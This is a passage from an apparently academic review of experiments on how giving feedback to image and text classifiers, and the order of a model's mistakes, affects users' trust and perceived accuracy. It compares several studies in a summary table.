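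The moderation experiment in *When AI moderates online content* also fits this pattern, since the chance to give feedback raised trust. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports a similar result for racial bias in AI. Inviting feedback gave people a stronger sense of agency and was associated with greater trust, as shown in their behaviour, but it made the system less usable for white participants when the system performed without bias.

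The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. Honeycutt and colleagues never varied subjectivity within one experiment, as they acknowledge, and the image and text tasks differ in many other ways:

- The text classifier showed the words behind each prediction. A box around a face is the prediction itself and explains little.
- Participants saw 30 photographs per round but only 15 passages, and each passage took longer to judge.
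- In the image experiment, people who corrected boxes had work to do only when the system was wrong. People who edited word lists could also change the list under a correct prediction.

The last difference suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on subjectivity. If mistakes damage trust because people spend extra time on them, then a task that makes people work on good and bad predictions alike should damage trust less. This would follow from the researchers' idea about memory, and it would apply equally to objective corrections.

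The text task was not particularly subjective either. Every passage clearly belonged to one of the two subjects, so people who corrected a prediction were correcting an objective error, yet they trusted the classifier about as much as people who gave it no feedback. This is limited evidence against the explanation, because with only two subjects, calling a prediction wrong already corrects it, and the two groups differed mainly in what they believed would happen to their answers. Still, the text experiments contained objective faults, including three corrupted words, and participants showed no sign of distrust.

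A failure to find an effect is also not proof that there is none. Suppose that editing words really lowered trust by as much as correcting boxes did in 2020. A direct comparison of two groups would then have had a chance of about 58% of detecting it among the crowdworkers and 41% among the students. Both experiments would have missed it about one time in four. (The published test on the students' trust seems to include ten people whom the researchers had otherwise excluded for poor answers, which may have blurred the result further.)

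No one tested whether the effect of feedback differs between images and text. One experiment found a significant effect and others did not, which can happen even when the true effects are the same. For trust, the contrast between images and text depends entirely on the 2020 data, because the 2026 image experiment found no significant difference either.

The evidence for the opposite trends over time is stronger, since estimates fell for images and rose for text in every group. But the trends were similar whether or not people gave feedback, so they are weak evidence about its effect. A proper test would use one text classifier and one way of correcting it, and vary only whether the question has an agreed answer. For example, some participants could correct the words behind a decision about a message's topic, and others the words behind a decision about whether it is offensive.

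### Whether early mistakes colour later corrections

People who correct a model see its explanations one after another, usually in an order the program chooses. The program often starts with the cases the model is least certain about, so the worst explanations may come first. Teso and Kersting warned that arbitrarily bad early explanations might confuse people. If bad early explanations also made people suspicious of later ones, or if a run of good ones made people careless, the order would affect the quality of the corrections, an influence psychologists call an *order effect*.

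Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), tested this with 713 people from Prolific. Participants saw blurred photographs, each showing one face and a box attributed to a fictitious model. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Some boxes fitted the face exactly, some overlapped it by a quarter and some missed it.

Pesenti and colleagues measured behaviour as well as opinions. *Feedback accuracy* is the share of the face's true position that the participant's final box covers, and *agreement* is the share of the model's box that the same final box covers. If the model's box overlaps the face by a quarter and a participant moves it exactly onto the face, feedback accuracy is 1 and agreement is 0.25. High agreement is a sign of trust when the model is wrong, because a participant who relies on the model will move a bad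 box too little or not at all.

In the first experiment, 359 people reviewed 40 photographs in one session. The model placed 60% of the boxes correctly overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed level for a third. The order made almost no difference to the quality of the corrections: average feedback accuracy was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75 respectively.

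The timing of the model's mistakes had a small effect on how much people agreed with it, and only where the face was hard to find and the model's box was wrong. In those cases, people who had seen most of the mistakes early had an agreement score of 0.19, against 0.24 for each of the other groups. Correcting all these boxes perfectly would have given a score of 0.125, so every group leaned slightly towards the model, but people who saw mistakes early leaned less. Participants seem not to have been aware of this, since the three groups rated the model almost identically (3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 out of 7).

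The second experiment, with 354 people, had two sessions of 40 photographs. In the first session, people saw the model place 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes correctly, depending on their group. After a five-second pause for a supposed update, everyone saw the same second session, in which 60% were correct. The model's accuracy in the first session had no detectable effect on people's later agreement with it or their ratings of it. Average feedback accuracy was 0.78 in all three groups.

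These results are more reassuring than the null results on text because Pesenti and colleagues calculated beforehand how many people they needed to detect a fairly small effect. The researchers suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated. That is possible, but every participant heard about the update, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the announcement mattered. Seeing forty new photographs might have been enough to replace the old impression.

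The experiments do not show whether correcting a model lowers trust in it, because every participant made corrections. They are also a weaker test of the effects of believing that a model learns than the work by Honeycutt and colleagues. According to the instructions printed in the longer version of *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), participants in the first experiment read nothing about learning, and those in the second read that the model would learn from "various users". A participant might reasonably have thought that one person's corrections would hardly count.

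The order in which mistakes appear can matter more when nobody makes corrections. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people watch a classifier flag dangerous images for the military or for a social media company. It made at most one mistake in 14 images. Average trust was 2.72 out of 5 when a serious mistake came last and 3.35 when a mild one did, and the loss of trust was concentrated in the military scenario. Participants who saw the mistake at the start had time to watch the classifier recover. In the experiments by Pesenti and colleagues, 16 of 40 boxes were bad, so no single mistake stood out in this way. The number of mistakes, rather than whether people gave feedback, may explain why order mattered more in the study by Freel, Pias and colleagues.

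Only some of this applies to text. Pesenti and colleagues meant the box to explain why the model thought a photograph contained a face. But the instructions described a model trained to locate faces, so to participants the box was the model's answer rather than its reasoning. Moving the box is therefore closer to correcting a label than to rejecting a word. A box also has one correct position, so the researchers could score every correction, which is seldom possible for a list of words.

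The small order effect appeared only when people were unsure, so it may also arise with text, where people are often unsure about words such as "tonight" in the hockey example. Seeing several bad explanations first might make them quicker to reject such words later. That would help if the words were shortcuts, but do harm if they were odd but informative, like "problems" in favourable product reviews. No experiment has tested this with a text classifier.

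### How far the findings on trust conflict

In the 2020 study, correcting boxes lowered participants' trust. Choosing words raised trust in the email experiment with the weak model. The table shows the main comparisons.

| Study | Task and accuracy seen by participants | Comparison | Trust | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Faces, 80% on average | Correcting boxes or judging them | Lower | Lower |
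| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, images | Faces, 80% | Correcting boxes or judging them | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, text | Textbook passages, 80% | Editing words, correcting labels or no feedback | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak model | Emails, 75% | Choosing words or no feedback | Higher | Lower |
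| Smith-Renner and colleagues, strong model | Emails, 90% | Choosing words or no feedback | Lower if there was no explanation | No significant difference |

The results on perceived accuracy conflict little. Where detailed feedback had a significant effect, it made people think the model was less accurate, though the result for the weak email classifier is doubtful because the paper contradicts itself about it. There was no statistically significant increase in perceived accuracy in any test. If the effect is real, it appears to be small.

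The findings on trust conflict partly because the statements were worded differently. The email workers' statement was about future use, after a promised update, while those used by Honeycutt and colleagues were about how the system performs now. Someone who has just corrected a classifier 20 times can consistently think that it is poor now and that it will be worth using later. The ratings of the weak model fit this explanation, since people perceived its current accuracy as lower but had more trust in it for future use.

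Wording cannot explain all the results, because the same statement about future use produced lower trust in the strong model when people chose words without an explanation. Feedback also lowered trust in the face detector, although its 80% accuracy was closer to that of the weak email classifier than the strong one. This is evidence against the idea that people welcome giving feedback when a model is bad and worry when it is good.

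The timing of the update may also explain the difference. The email workers were only promised an improvement, while participants in the other experiments saw what followed each supposed update, so disappointment might have lowered trust in the face detector. This explanation fits poorly with the 2020 results, in which people who saw accuracy rise from 70% to 90% lost as much trust as the others, as far as the experiment could tell.

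Expected improvement explains trust better for text classifiers. With the weak email classifier, people who chose words expected more improvement and reported more trust than those who gave no feedback. In the textbook experiments, every group thought the classifier was improving, and trust did not differ detectably between them. With the strong email classifier, however, choosing words also raised expectations but lowered trust when there was no explanation.

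Another possibility is that seeing an explanation matters more than how subjective the task is. Everyone in the textbook experiments saw the words behind each prediction, so the comparable people in the email experiments are those who saw explanations. Among them, the share who trusted the model was higher for those who chose words than for those who gave no feedback, by 15 percentage points for the weak model and 10 for the strong one. Trust in the strong model was lower with feedback only when people had to supply words without seeing the program's own. The people who corrected boxes also couldn't see the system's reasons. The weak email classifier is an exception, because choosing words went with more trust even without explanations. With about 30 people in each of these groups, either the pattern or the exception could be due to chance.
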